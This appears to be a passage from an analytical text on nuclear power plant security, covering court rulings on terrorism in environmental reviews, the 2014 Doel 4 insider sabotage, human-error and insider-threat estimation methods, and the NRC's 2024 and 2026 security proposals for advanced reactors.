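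The court also rejected the other two reasons. The groups had asked for the range of likely results of an attack, not a worst-case analysis of the most extreme result imaginable. As for secrecy, the Supreme Court had held in 1981 that the Navy must carry out an environmental review even where it could not publish the results. Secrecy might therefore justify a more limited procedure, but it did not remove the duty to carry out a review. It also did not explain why the NRC would not listen to information that the residents wanted to give it.

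The court left the NRC free to choose its method and did not say that the risk was significant. Pacific Gas and Electric asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Justice Department opposed the request in its brief, *Pacific Gas & Elec. Co. v. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace*. The Supreme Court did not hear the case.

The NRC then wrote a supplement to its environmental assessment. An agency can rely on this shorter form of review only if it finds that the project will have no significant impact. Otherwise it must prepare a full impact statement. The NRC did not prepare one, so adding terrorism had evidently not changed its conclusion that the store would do no significant harm.

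Mothers for Peace challenged the supplement as inadequate and asked for a closed hearing at which it could see the sensitive security information. Thomas (2011), again writing for the court in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*, rejected both the challenge and the request, so the group could not check all of the information behind the terrorism analysis it had won.

### The licence renewal at Oyster Creek

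In July 2005 the owner of Oyster Creek, on the New Jersey coast, applied to run the plant for another 20 years. The state's Department of Environmental Protection wanted the NRC to study an attack by aircraft, including ways to limit the damage from any core melt it might cause. The NRC's licensing board ruled that terrorism was outside the scope of both environmental law and licence renewal. The commissioners agreed with the board in 2007, the year after they lost the California case. They said that the risk of attack depended on political, social and economic factors outside the licensing process, and that an earlier review had in any case covered sabotage.

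The state appealed to the Third Circuit, which had decided the Limerick case twenty years before. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Roth, 2009), the court upheld the NRC's decision on two grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The first ground was causation. The Supreme Court had held in 1983 that an agency must study an effect only if the effect has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the agency's decision. It compared this to the rule in injury cases that people are liable only for harm that follows closely enough from what they did. In the 1983 case, neighbours of Three Mile Island had argued that restarting the plant would damage their mental health because they feared another accident. The Court found the connection too distant, but added that the effects of an actual accident would be an entirely different matter.

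The two appeals courts read this precedent differently. Thomas described a chain from the agency's decision to a change in the physical environment, and from that change to its effect on people. He thought the 1983 test applied to the second link, but the dispute at Diablo Canyon was about the first. Roth applied the test to the connection between renewing a licence and an attack. She also discussed a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court excused a truck regulator from studying the effects of Mexican trucks it had no power to keep out of the country. The comparison is imperfect because the NRC can't control who flies over a reactor, but it can refuse a licence or require a stronger building.

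The causation argument does not depend on the limits of PRA. Even with a perfect estimate of how often terrorists would attack Oyster Creek, the licence would have been no closer to being the cause.

The second ground was that the NRC had already done enough. In a 1996 review covering licence renewals at all plants, it had said that it could not accurately quantify the threat of sabotage but did not reasonably expect sabotage to occur. If it did, the NRC had said, the core damage and releases would be no worse than those from accidents that begin inside the plant. According to Roth, New Jersey had offered no evidence against this and had not shown that a more meaningful study was possible.

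Like Rasmussen's team in 1975, the NRC used the worst accidents as an upper bound on the consequences of sabotage. Such a bound can't show how likely a successful attack is or which safeguards would help. New Jersey had asked specifically about safeguards against an aircraft attack. A pump that would prevent a meltdown after a pipe break may be useless if burning aviation fuel has destroyed its room.

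### The conflict between the courts

Within two weeks of the Oyster Creek ruling, Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts were now in conflict. They disagreed mainly over causation and remoteness. Neither court held that an agency may ignore a risk simply because it has not quantified it, and the Third Circuit had said in a 1989 footnote that an agency may not.

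The Supreme Court has not resolved the conflict over whether an agency may exclude terrorism altogether. In May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, it told courts to defer substantially to agencies about what an environmental review should cover, and held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects. The decision probably makes a victory like the one in 2006 harder to repeat.

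### An unquantified risk and a negligible one

The NRC combined several claims in these cases, but only its claim that nobody knows the frequency of attacks follows from the limits of PRA. That claim justifies leaving the frequency blank in an environmental review, but not leaving out the consequences, which the agency can estimate without knowing the frequency.

An agency that dismisses an attack as too remote, meaning too unlikely, needs evidence that the frequency is low. It can sometimes provide this without a best estimate, by showing that the frequency must be below some limit. But the limit set by the worldwide record of attacks on reactors is too high to dismiss, because nuclear analysts study accidents a hundred times rarer. The risk of an attack on a reactor is therefore unquantified, and nobody has shown that it is negligible.

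The argument that security rules already deal with terrorism is about which part of the agency should do the work, so it does not depend on whether the frequency of attacks is known. It was weakest for the aircraft attacks that Utah and New Jersey had raised, because the NRC does not require guards to defend against them. The argument for secrecy does not depend on an unknown frequency either, since a precise estimate of how a plant would fail under attack might need more protection from publication than a vague one.

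The NRC had a legitimate worry in 2002 that assuming an attack would distort the comparison of costs and benefits. If a review counts the damage from an attack as though the attack were certain, almost any safeguard looks worth buying. A review can avoid this by reporting the attack rate above which a safeguard is worth buying, a threshold like the one for choosing between guard training and a spare generator. Suppose a barrier costs $1 million and would prevent $2 billion in damage from a successful attack at any time during a 20-year licence. It is worth buying if such attacks happen at that plant more often than once in 40,000 years ($1 million / (20 years × $2 billion) = 1/40,000 per year). The commissioners could then say whether they believed the true rate was higher or lower, and residents could see what that belief implied about the barrier.

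## Doel 4 and the difference between a malicious insider and human error

The residents who went to court over terrorism were mostly worried about attackers from outside the plant. At the Belgian reactor Doel 4 in 2014, the culprit was probably someone with authorized access.

Doel 4 is one of four reactors that Electrabel operates at a site near Antwerp. On 5 August it shut down automatically because its steam turbine had lost its lubricating oil. Somebody had manually opened a valve on a pipe meant to drain the oil quickly into an emergency tank in case of fire. About 65,000 litres ran out in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The turbine shaft seized, but the turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant and the reactor was unharmed. Doel 4 did not restart until 19 December. BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster, puts the cost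 of the repairs and lost production at nearly 140 million euros.

### Mistake or sabotage

A worker could have opened the same valve by mistake. A plant has thousands of valves, and people sometimes turn the wrong one or forget to close one after a test. A few days after the shutdown, World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) reported that the valve was undamaged and that a worker had probably left it open. Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control, already suspected a deliberate act.

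Other evidence supported the regulator. Nobody had given an order to open the valve. According to BRF, the culprit had also turned the sign that shows the valve's position, so it still read "closed". The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* adds that investigators found locks filled with glue and pumps that somebody had shut down.

Bayes' theorem shows why a detail like the sign matters. Suppose an investigator initially thinks a mistake is 100 times as likely as sabotage. A worker who opens a valve by mistake might leave the sign wrong 1 time in 1,000, while a saboteur might turn it half the time. The false sign is then 500 times as likely under sabotage, so the odds shift from 100 to 1 for a mistake to 5 to 1 for sabotage. These numbers are invented, but the open valve looked the same either way, so the evidence for intent came from the circumstances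 around it.

The investigators concluded that an employee or contractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had done it, but they could not find out who. No camera covered the valve, and the badge system let in so many people that the list of suspects was too long. After seven years the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone, leaving federal prosecutors to decide whether to send anybody to court. BRF dates the closure to 2022 and reported in August 2024 that the case was still unsolved. The motive is also unknown. Investigators considered terrorism and a grudge against management, and nobody claimed responsibility.

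### How analysts estimate human error

Human reliability analysis is the part of a PRA that estimates the probabilities of human mistakes, such as the 1-in-1,000 chance that the technician in the invented plant leaves a train switched off. Analysts distinguish errors of omission, in which somebody skips a necessary step, from errors of commission, in which somebody does something wrong. The Three Mile Island accident involved both. Workers had left valves closed on the backup feedwater lines, and operators later cut back the emergency cooling because misleading instrument readings made them think the reactor had too much water.

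The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published its handbook in 1983. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. Skipping an item on a long checklist, for example, has a probability of about 3 in 1,000. The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions such as stress, training and the quality of the labels. Moderately high stress doubles the probability for an experienced worker following a step-by-step procedure and quadruples it for a novice.

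THERP also lets analysts account for dependence between people. Suppose a worker opens the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000, and a checker misses such a mistake 1 time in 10. If they work independently, the probability that the mistake is made and missed is 0.003 × 0.1, or 0.0003. But a checker who trusts the worker, or stands beside him reading the same misleading label, is more likely to miss it. Analysts choose one of five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for the checker's chance of missing the mistake. For high dependence, the formula is (1 + N)/2, where N is the checker's chance of missing it when working independently.

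| Dependence between worker and checker | Checker misses the mistake | Mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.0003 |
| Low | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.0007 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.0017 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.003 |

Dependence between a worker and a checker is the human version of common-cause failure. When it is high, the checker catches fewer than half of the worker's mistakes, and a third person with the same habits would not help much.

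THERP works best for routine steps. The NRC developed ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, in the 1990s to deal with errors of commission by competent operators, which had contributed to several serious accidents. Analysts using ATHEANA look for "error-forcing contexts", combinations of plant conditions and working conditions that make the wrong action look right. The probability of an unsafe action is the sum over all the contexts:

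P(unsafe action) = Σ P(contextᵢ) × P(unsafe action, given contextᵢ)

Suppose operators wrongly shut off a cooling pump in 1 of 10,000 ordinary emergencies. In 1 emergency in 100, however, a faulty gauge makes the pump look unnecessary, and they shut it off half the time. The overall probability of a wrong shutoff is about 0.0051 per emergency, and nearly all of it is due to the faulty gauge. More training in ordinary emergencies would hardly change the result, but a second gauge of a different type might.

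### The same valve, opened on purpose

Both methods apply to people who are trying to do their jobs. For an insider who has decided to open the valve, the first factor in the example rises from 0.003 to nearly 1. The clear labels and good training that prevent mistakes also help him find the right valve.

The second factor depends on concealment and collusion. If the insider has turned the position sign and the checker looks only at that, the checker will almost always miss the change. If the checker is an accomplice, the second factor is 1. Suppose an insider who tries to hide the open valve succeeds 9 times in 10. That probability, 0.9, is 3,000 times the figure for a mistake.

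*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a study in which researchers tried to beat 120 types of seal that organisations use to show whether anyone has opened a container. They could defeat every type without the usual inspection noticing, in about five minutes on average. In a separate test, a security expert carried a sample past a company's radiation detector undetected three times out of five, although the company had been confident that the detector would catch it. Five trials are too few for a good estimate, but a detection rate measured on people who aren't hiding anything is clearly a poor guide to the rate for people who are.

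If staff operate valves like this one 1,000 times a year, they will make about 0.3 undetected mistakes a year. We cannot convert the 0.9 into a yearly figure in the same way, because the rate at which insiders decide to act is as uncertain as the rate of outside attacks.

Comparing the insider with human error still helps in choosing safeguards. A second independent checker cuts undetected mistakes from 0.0003 to 0.00003 per operation, but does nothing about the insider if both checkers read the same false sign. Measuring the oil level in the tank would help against both, as would a lock on the valve, particularly if the key is in a cabinet that records who opened it. Electrabel put additional locks on major installations after the incident, according to *Doel 4*, a statement on its website.

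An insider can also make honest colleagues commit errors. An insider who tampers with a gauge creates the kind of misleading context that ATHEANA analysts look for, and the operators may then shut off the pump themselves. Security planners can therefore use a list of error-forcing contexts much as they use a list of minimal cut sets.

### Access, knowledge and authority

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes guidance on nuclear security, describes insiders by their access, knowledge and authority. Access determines which equipment a person can reach without setting off an alarm. Knowledge determines whether he can pick out the equipment that matters and avoid the checks. Authority determines what he can make other people do or persuade them to overlook. Planners ask what somebody in each job at a plant could do with these advantages. They also ask whether an insider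 would help passively or actively, as in the design basis threat, and whether he would use violence.

An insider's knowledge can matter more than rank. Bunn and Sagan cite Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow. He worked in counterintelligence, searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided jobs that would have required a lie-detector test. Authority was the main problem at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, where managers at the security contractor told their officers up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target in exercises. The managers apparently wanted good scores and the bonuses tied to them.

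Whether guards can interrupt an attack in time is a poor measure of protection against insiders, who can carry out part of the sabotage one day and the rest weeks later. Each part may look like poor maintenance. In 2012 staff at the San Onofre plant in California found engine coolant in the oil of an emergency diesel generator, which would have made the generator fail if the plant had needed it. The company told the NRC it had evidence of possible tampering. Frequent tests of standby equipment limit how long such damage can go undetected, whatever its cause.

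Plants use two main rules to limit what one person can do alone. Under a two-person rule, nobody enters certain areas or does certain work without a colleague who could recognise and report a wrong action. Separation of duties divides a sensitive job, so that the person who repairs a pump doesn't also test it and sign it off. Using different crews for train A and train B also limits insiders, and it prevents the same mistake from disabling both trains.

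Belgium adopted the "four eyes principle", its name for the two-person rule, after the sabotage at Doel 4. World Nuclear News' *Restart of Doel 4 brought forward* reports that the regulator also required more cameras, changes to the badge system, and extra checks that safety equipment was correctly set up. The extra checks would have been sensible even if a worker had opened the valve by mistake.

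A two-person rule is strongest if willing insiders are rare and don't know each other. If 1 employee in 1,000 would sabotage the plant, the chance that two chosen at random would both be willing is 1 in a million. But accomplices don't meet at random, and if a tenth of the willing employees have recruited the partner they work with, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear facilities, about 10 percent of which involved several insiders, and a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated such a conspiracy as highly credible.

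A two-person rule can fail even if both people are loyal. A bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage, and the managers helped them steal 26 million pounds. Prosecutors charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The threats against both families were a common cause that defeated the rule.

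### How well screening works

American plants check people's employment, credit and criminal records and have them assessed psychologically before giving them unescorted access. Supervisors and colleagues are then supposed to report worrying behaviour. The NRC relied partly on such screening when it set the 2003 design basis threat.

Bunn and Sagan doubt that one can rely so heavily on background checks. A check covers a person's past, but many insiders turn to crime only after some time in the job. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. As the bank robbery suggests, thieves can also coerce somebody who would pass any check.

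Observation by colleagues can fail as well. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He had unescorted access, but not to the vital areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported him. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Doel had a similar case. The Brussels Times reports that Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor who checked welds there for three years and could enter the most secure areas, left for Syria in November 2012. He had been gone for nearly two years when somebody drained the turbine oil, so his case shows only that the plant had given access to a man who later went to fight in a foreign war.

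Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of cases, colleagues or supervisors had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, and 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, dispute or demotion. To spot saboteurs, however, a manager needs to know what share of employees who behave worryingly are saboteurs, which these figures don't measure.

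Suppose one person in a workforce of 10,000 is planning sabotage, and colleagues notice and report worrying behaviour in 97 percent of saboteurs and 5 percent of everybody else. They will report about 500 people, each with about a 1 in 500 chance of being the saboteur. A manager can't fire all 500, and treating them as suspects would discourage further reports. A quiet conversation or a temporary limit on access is more realistic. The study also leaves out culprits whom nobody identified, like the one at Doel 4, and they may have been better at hiding their intentions.

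None of this gives a failure rate for screening. Calculating one would require knowing how many of the people who passed, and how many of those turned away, would have attacked. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, an overview of 35 years of personnel-security research, describes progress on some kinds of insider threat but also significant gaps. Screening probably removes some dangerous people and may deter others from applying, but a plant can't treat it as a barrier with a known probability of failure, as it would a pump.

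### Insiders who mean no harm

Error and malice are harder to separate in practice than in the calculations. Under the IAEA's 2008 definition, an insider is an adversary with authorised access, and an adversary is anyone who performs or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan object that this leaves out people who do something dangerous on purpose without intending harm. At the Ignalina nuclear plant in Lithuania, an employee allegedly put a virus into the control system to show that security needed improving and to earn a reward for finding the problem. The tables used in human reliability analysis would not cover this act, and screening for loyalty to the plant might not have flagged him.

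Ordinary carelessness can also help an attacker. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building that stored weapons-grade uranium. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had stopped checking alarms promptly. An analyst could have used the same methods as for any other tired worker to estimate how likely the guards were to ignore an alarm.

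Because of this mixture of causes, Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection, realistic tests, and plans for limiting the damage if prevention fails. They also want plants to deal with employees' grievances, which is fairly cheap, and to share reports of security incidents as they already do for accidents. Having fewer rules might also improve compliance. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30 percent of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or harmful, and employees who meet senseless rules tend to take the others less seriously.

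### The changes the NRC proposed in 2026

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) made a similar argument about unnecessary rules when it proposed changes to its security and fitness-for-duty requirements in June. President Trump had ordered the commission in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens in its security rules and respond to "credible risks". Part of the proposal concerns access authorisation, the process of deciding who may enter a plant without an escort. The commission wants to prescribe fewer methods in its physical security rules, including those on access, and judge plants more by results.

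Under the fitness-for-duty changes, plants would do fewer random drug and alcohol tests on most employees but keep the existing rate for those in critical safety or security jobs. They could escort workers building a reactor instead of putting them through a testing programme. The NRC says the changes reflect experience since it last overhauled these rules in 2008 and would bring some of its testing requirements into line with those of other federal agencies.

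Current rules require each plant to conduct random drug tests each year equal in number to half its workforce. Because the draw is random, a given employee has about a 61 percent chance of going a year without a test. If the NRC halved the rate, that chance would rise to about 78 percent. Concentrating the tests on critical jobs makes sense for preventing mistakes, since an intoxicated clerk is unlikely to damage a reactor. But an insider can damage equipment unrelated to his job, so tests meant to prevent sabotage should depend on which areas people can enter. Drug tests are a weak defence against saboteurs in any case, because most people who use drugs are not planning an attack and a saboteur may well be sober.

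Escorting, by contrast, doesn't depend on judging a person's character, and it can work against both mistakes and sabotage if the escort understands what the worker is doing. It works less well if one escort has to watch a large crew or can't tell a bad weld from a good one. Much of the vandalism in the Pacific Northwest study took place on construction sites, and a defect from that stage may stay hidden until the plant is running.

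The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers spent fuel storage and classified information, would save about $45 million to $52 million a year. One extra incident as expensive as Doel 4 every three years or so, anywhere in the country, would cancel that saving. This seems unlikely, so the proposal looks worthwhile if only commercial losses are counted. The result is less clear for sabotage that damages a core. If such an event cost $100 billion, the savings would disappear once the changes caused one extra event every 2,000 years across roughly 95 American reactors, or one per 190,000 reactor-years. The worldwide record of 20,000 reactor-years is much too short to detect a change that small, so the NRC has to rely on judgement about how much each check contributes.

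## Security rules for small and advanced reactors

Regulators who can't estimate how often attacks will happen can still estimate how much harm an attack would do. If it would do very little, the plant may not need many guards. Since 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been trying to write rules based on this idea for new kinds of reactor.

The NRC's security proposals use the term "advanced reactors" for two groups. Small modular reactors are cooled by ordinary water, like today's American plants, but produce much less power. Non-light-water reactors are cooled by something else, such as gas, liquid metal or molten salt. Many of these designs contain less radioactive material than a large reactor and would release it more slowly after losing their cooling. Guards at existing plants are required to prevent core damage, but that requirement makes little sense for some molten salt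 reactors, because their fuel is already liquid.

### The cost of ten armed responders

Current rules require a power plant to have at least ten armed responders on site, whatever the size of its reactor. If an owner needs five employees to fill each post around the clock, and each employee costs $150,000 a year, ten posts cost $7.5 million a year. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time, this adds about $1 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 50-megawatt reactor it adds $19, and for a 5-megawatt reactor $190, which would probably make the electricity too expensive for most customers. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Alternate Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactor Proposed Rule* (2024) accepts that the current requirements may not be appropriate for small reactors.

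An owner can already ask for an exemption, or for approval of an alternative that protects the plant equally well, but the industry wanted something more predictable. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed basing eligibility for lighter security on the consequences of an attack. The NRC's commissioners approved a limited change to the rules in 2018. When the NRC asked for comments the next year, an industry group and a prospective applicant supported the idea, while members of the public and a non-governmental organisation opposed it.

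The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, also supported rules that reflect the risk of each design. Its president, Steve Nesbit, is quoted in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Persists with Higher than Necessary Hurdles*, a press release from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. He also asked the NRC to replace "high assurance" in its security rules with "reasonable assurance", which the NRC proposed in June 2026.

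### The dose test of August 2024

In *Proposed Rule*, Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners to let the staff publish a proposal for advanced reactors. The commissioners agreed almost two years later (Herrera, 2024, *Staff Requirements*), and the proposal came out in August 2024.

To qualify for lighter security, an owner would have to show that radiation doses from a release caused by an attack would not exceed two reference values, both 25 rem. One applies to a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the owner controls, over any two-hour period. The other applies to a person at the outer edge of the low population zone, which is further out, for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass. Designers already use both values to test how well a plant would contain an accident.

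The calculation is harder for an attack. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors Proposed Rule*, an internal critique that the agency later released, sets out the steps. The analyst identifies what the attackers in the design basis threat could do, then estimates how much of the fuel and equipment they would damage, what fraction of the radioactive material would escape, and how it would spread. The analyst does not have to estimate how often such an attack happens.

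The critique describes two scenarios that an applicant should consider. In one, the attackers destroy some or all of the target sets and nobody acts to limit the release, so the design alone must keep the dose below 25 rem. In the other, staff and outside responders stop the attackers and limit the release before the dose gets that high. An applicant could therefore take credit for human action as well as for the reactor's physical properties.

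A qualifying plant could have fewer than ten armed responders, or none if it relied on the police or on armed responders based elsewhere. It could also slow attackers with smoke or irritants, or count the time they would need to cross rough ground, instead of building more walls. Its second alarm station could be off site and shared with other plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not have required owners to submit the dose analysis for approval. Owners would have described it in their applications, kept it until the plant closed permanently, and produced it for an audit or inspection. This is a light review for a calculation that might let an owner remove every guard from a site.

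The proposal apparently never became law. When the NRC proposed its next changes in June 2026, it did not mention these alternatives in its description of the existing rules, and it offered a broader version of the alternatives.

### Part 53 and the June 2026 proposal

In March 2026 the NRC finalized Part 53, a separate set of licensing rules for new reactors. The draft had included a "graded approach" to physical protection, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025). Under the final rules, applicants can follow either the existing security requirements or a new version that gives them more freedom in how they comply. They must also consider safety and security together while designing the plant. The NRC explained that the two versions differ largely because the designers of the existing fleet did not consider security at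 the start. Some Part 53 plants that meet a further test can also use simpler rules for screening staff.

The June 2026 proposal would offer the new version to applicants under the older licensing rules too. It would also rewrite the existing requirements, changing the purpose of a plant's defences from preventing core damage and sabotage of spent fuel to preventing a release from any source that exceeds the dose reference values. Existing plants could comply by carrying on as they do now.

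The Nuclear Regulatory Commission would then make most of a plant's security obligations depend on whether it has an "achievable target set". A target set is achievable if it meets three conditions:

- The attackers in the design basis threat could destroy or disable it.
- Nobody could limit the damage in time once the attackers were no longer able to interfere.
- Its loss would irreversibly lead to a dose above the reference values.

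If an owner shows that the plant has no such target set, without relying on action by people or security systems, the plant is exempt from the rest of the main security rule. It must still follow separate rules, such as those on drug testing, sensitive information and theft. But it no longer has to assess employees psychologically or fully train them to watch for signs of trouble in colleagues. It could instead give them brief advice, like the slogan "If you see something, say something". This is consistent to a point, because screening insiders matters less if no insider within the design basis threat could cause a serious release.

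An owner may also need to rely on active measures, such as operators refilling a tank, to show that a plant has no achievable target set. In that case the main security rule still applies, but the owner can limit the security programme to making sure those measures will work during an attack. A plant with an achievable target set needs a full programme.

The NRC would give credit for an operator's preventive action only if there is enough time, the area is safe enough to work in, and the attackers cannot interfere. The equipment must also be in place and reserved for the job, and there must be written procedures and regular training. These conditions address much of the uncertainty in the Browns Ferry calculation, in which Rasmussen's team had to guess how quickly crews could improvise repairs in a smoky building.

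The proposal includes armed response in its examples of active measures, but when owners identify target sets, it forbids them to assume that the guards will win. They may count the time that guards would gain for the operators. The two provisions can be consistent if guards get credit only for delay, but the NRC should say so plainly.

Owners would have to document the target-set analysis and keep the record, but the section on target sets does not require them to submit it for approval. The NRC would review the overall security plan for a new plant, and inspectors would check the result if an existing plant changed its defences.

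The proposal would also relax the rules for large plants. It would remove the minimum of ten responders for every plant and let owners decide how many they need. Owners would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year. The NRC argues that the guards' training programmes are mature and that each plant would still hold at least one full exercise a year. It projects that the whole package would save $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The comment period ran until 27 July 2026.

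### One reactor that qualifies and one that doesn't

A small gas-cooled reactor can use fuel made of tiny particles, each inside a coating that holds in the radioactive material even at very high temperatures. After a shutdown, its heat can escape through the vessel walls into the ground without pumps. In that design, attackers who cut the power and wrecked every machine on the site would not overheat the fuel.

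That result comes almost directly from the accident analysis, but it is not sufficient, because no ordinary accident places an explosive charge against the reactor vessel. The analyst must also determine what the largest bomb in the design basis threat could do to the reactor's fuel and to any used fuel in storage. If, for example, the worst of these attacks would give a person at the boundary 3 rem, the reactor qualifies for the exemption.

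In a hypothetical example, a small water-cooled reactor sits in a deep pool, and natural circulation keeps it cool for days after an accident without pumps. But attackers could blow a hole in the pool, and the dose at the boundary would reach 60 rem if nobody replaced the water. If the fuel would stay covered for ten hours and the operators could refill the pool within two hours of regaining access, the outcome depends on whether the attackers can stop them from refilling it in time.

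| Reactor and response | Worst dose at the boundary | Result under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-cooled, nobody acts | 3 rem | Exempt from most of the main security rule |
| Water-cooled, operators refill the pool in time | 1 rem | Security programme limited to protecting the refilling |
| Water-cooled, attackers have also destroyed the refilling equipment | 60 rem | Full security programme |

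The water-cooled reactor might look almost as good as the gas-cooled one in a PRA, because its pool rarely leaks by accident and a leak would rarely coincide with a failure of the refilling equipment. But attackers with enough explosives could cause both. The owner could move the reactor from the bottom row of the table to the middle one by adding a second refilling connection somewhere the attackers couldn't reach. The connection would be a one-time expense, whereas guards must be paid every year, and it would also help after an earthquake.

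The gas-cooled reactor's exemption depends heavily on the design basis threat. If the NRC later decided that attackers might have a larger bomb, the dose might rise from 3 to 40 rem, and the plant would need defences it was built without. The same could be true of an attack that the design basis threat leaves out, such as a deliberate airliner crash. Unlike a guarded plant, an exempt plant might have nobody on site to respond to an attack stronger than the one assumed. Its owner and the NRC therefore ought to know how the dose changes just beyond the assumed limit, as TEPCO's managers needed to know what a wave slightly higher than the design tsunami would do.

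The exemption also applies only to sabotage. Some advanced reactors will use uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, which is more attractive to thieves than ordinary reactor fuel. The NRC wrote its rules for guarding such moderately sensitive material in 1979. After 2001 it added security measures for more sensitive and less sensitive material, but none specific to this middle category, because only non-power reactors held it at the time. The June 2026 proposal would update those rules. For example, it would require the owner to detect a theft promptly and would allow the NRC to add measures at a particular site.

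### An objection from inside the NRC

Peter Lee, a senior program manager in the NRC's security office, objected to the advanced-reactor proposal before it reached the commissioners. In April 2022 he used the agency's non-concurrence process, which lets employees record their disagreement and get a written answer. The file for his case, NCP-2022-003, contains his objections and the replies. The NRC released it under the title *Implementation Guidance for NCP*.

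Lee's first complaint was that the dose analysis was a needless burden. An owner could already get approval for the same alternatives by showing that they protected the plant equally well, without calculating what would happen if they failed. He compared this to the rule on aircraft impacts, under which the NRC does not ask designers who have shown that a reactor would stay cool after a crash to calculate the dose that would result if cooling failed.

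He also objected to the reference value of 25 rem. Under it, a member of the public could receive 250 times the normal annual limit in two hours. That limit is 0.1 rem, excluding background radiation and medical treatment. The NRC sets the same 25 rem limit for emergency workers saving lives, unless they volunteer for more. According to a footnote in the regulation that introduced the value for accidents, it is not meant as an acceptable emergency dose for the public.

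Lee's third concern was that owners would rely on human actions instead of protected equipment. If an analysis showed that operators could keep the dose below 25 rem, an owner might stop guarding a pump or barrier that designers had considered necessary. But the commission's policy since 2008 had been to encourage designs that rely less on human actions.

The first objection is that the test requires too much of owners, while the other two are that it requires too little. Lee's remedy would have removed the dose test and let any advanced reactor use the alternatives, as long as its defences as a whole could still defeat the attackers in the design basis threat.

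Lee's supervisor, Anthony Bowers, agreed that nobody had done such an analysis and that no detailed guidance for it existed. But he thought Lee had misunderstood the 25 rem value. Bowers wrote that the value determined only which plants could use the alternatives and did not change the standard of protection on which target sets were based.

Mirela Gavrilas, the director who decided the case, gave a better reason for keeping the test. She argued that the new arrangements might be less reliable at stopping attackers, so the NRC should limit them to plants where a failure would do little harm. Her argument is sound as long as the dose calculation is right. If a plant's owner plans to rely on a police force that has never fought such an attack, it helps to know that losing would do little harm, whereas Lee's remedy would have left the public depending entirely on the police winning.

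Gavrilas replied that the 25 rem value was a benchmark for judging designs and that the legal limits on public exposure had not changed. The value applies to a hypothetical person who stands at the boundary for two hours, which few people would do during a nuclear emergency. She also pointed out that the NRC had considered the low likelihood of the accidents for which it uses the value. That point supports Lee's position more than hers. A dose may be tolerable if it results from an accident that nobody expects during the life of the plant, but the NRC has no comparable estimate of the likelihood of attacks. Lee had already made this argument, writing that the agency normally weighs consequence and likelihood together and that the proposal considered only consequence.

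In June 2022 Gavrilas concluded that the proposal needed no changes, and Lee maintained his objection. The 2026 version strengthens Lee's case. The dose reference values now define what a plant's defences must prevent and which target sets count, whereas before they were only an entry test for a few alternatives, so Bowers's reply no longer applies.

### Relying on the police

Under the 2024 proposal, a plant could use police or other armed responders from outside only if it had no armed responders of its own. The 2026 proposal allows a mixture of the two. An owner who wants to rely entirely on outside responders would need the commission's approval first.

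Police have further to travel than on-site guards, so the barriers have to delay attackers for longer. Suppose the police need 50 minutes after an alarm to reach a rural site in sufficient numbers and another 20 to stop the attackers. The obstacles between the first alarm and the last piece of equipment in a target set have to delay the attackers for at least 70 minutes. Thick concrete and underground construction can delay them that long in a new plant, but would be expensive to add to an old one. The owner must offer the police information and training, but neither the owner nor the NRC can make the police take part.

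In 2024 the NRC recognised that other events might delay the police, and it required owners to plan for this. It described these events as "outside of or independent from" the attack on the plant. A snowstorm is independent of an attack unless the attackers waited for it, but they might have made a bomb threat at a school 30 miles away to draw the police there. If the police are busy on 1 day in 100, an analyst who treats this as a random failure would assume they are available 99 percent of the time, but attackers who know the plan could try to keep them busy on the day of the attack.

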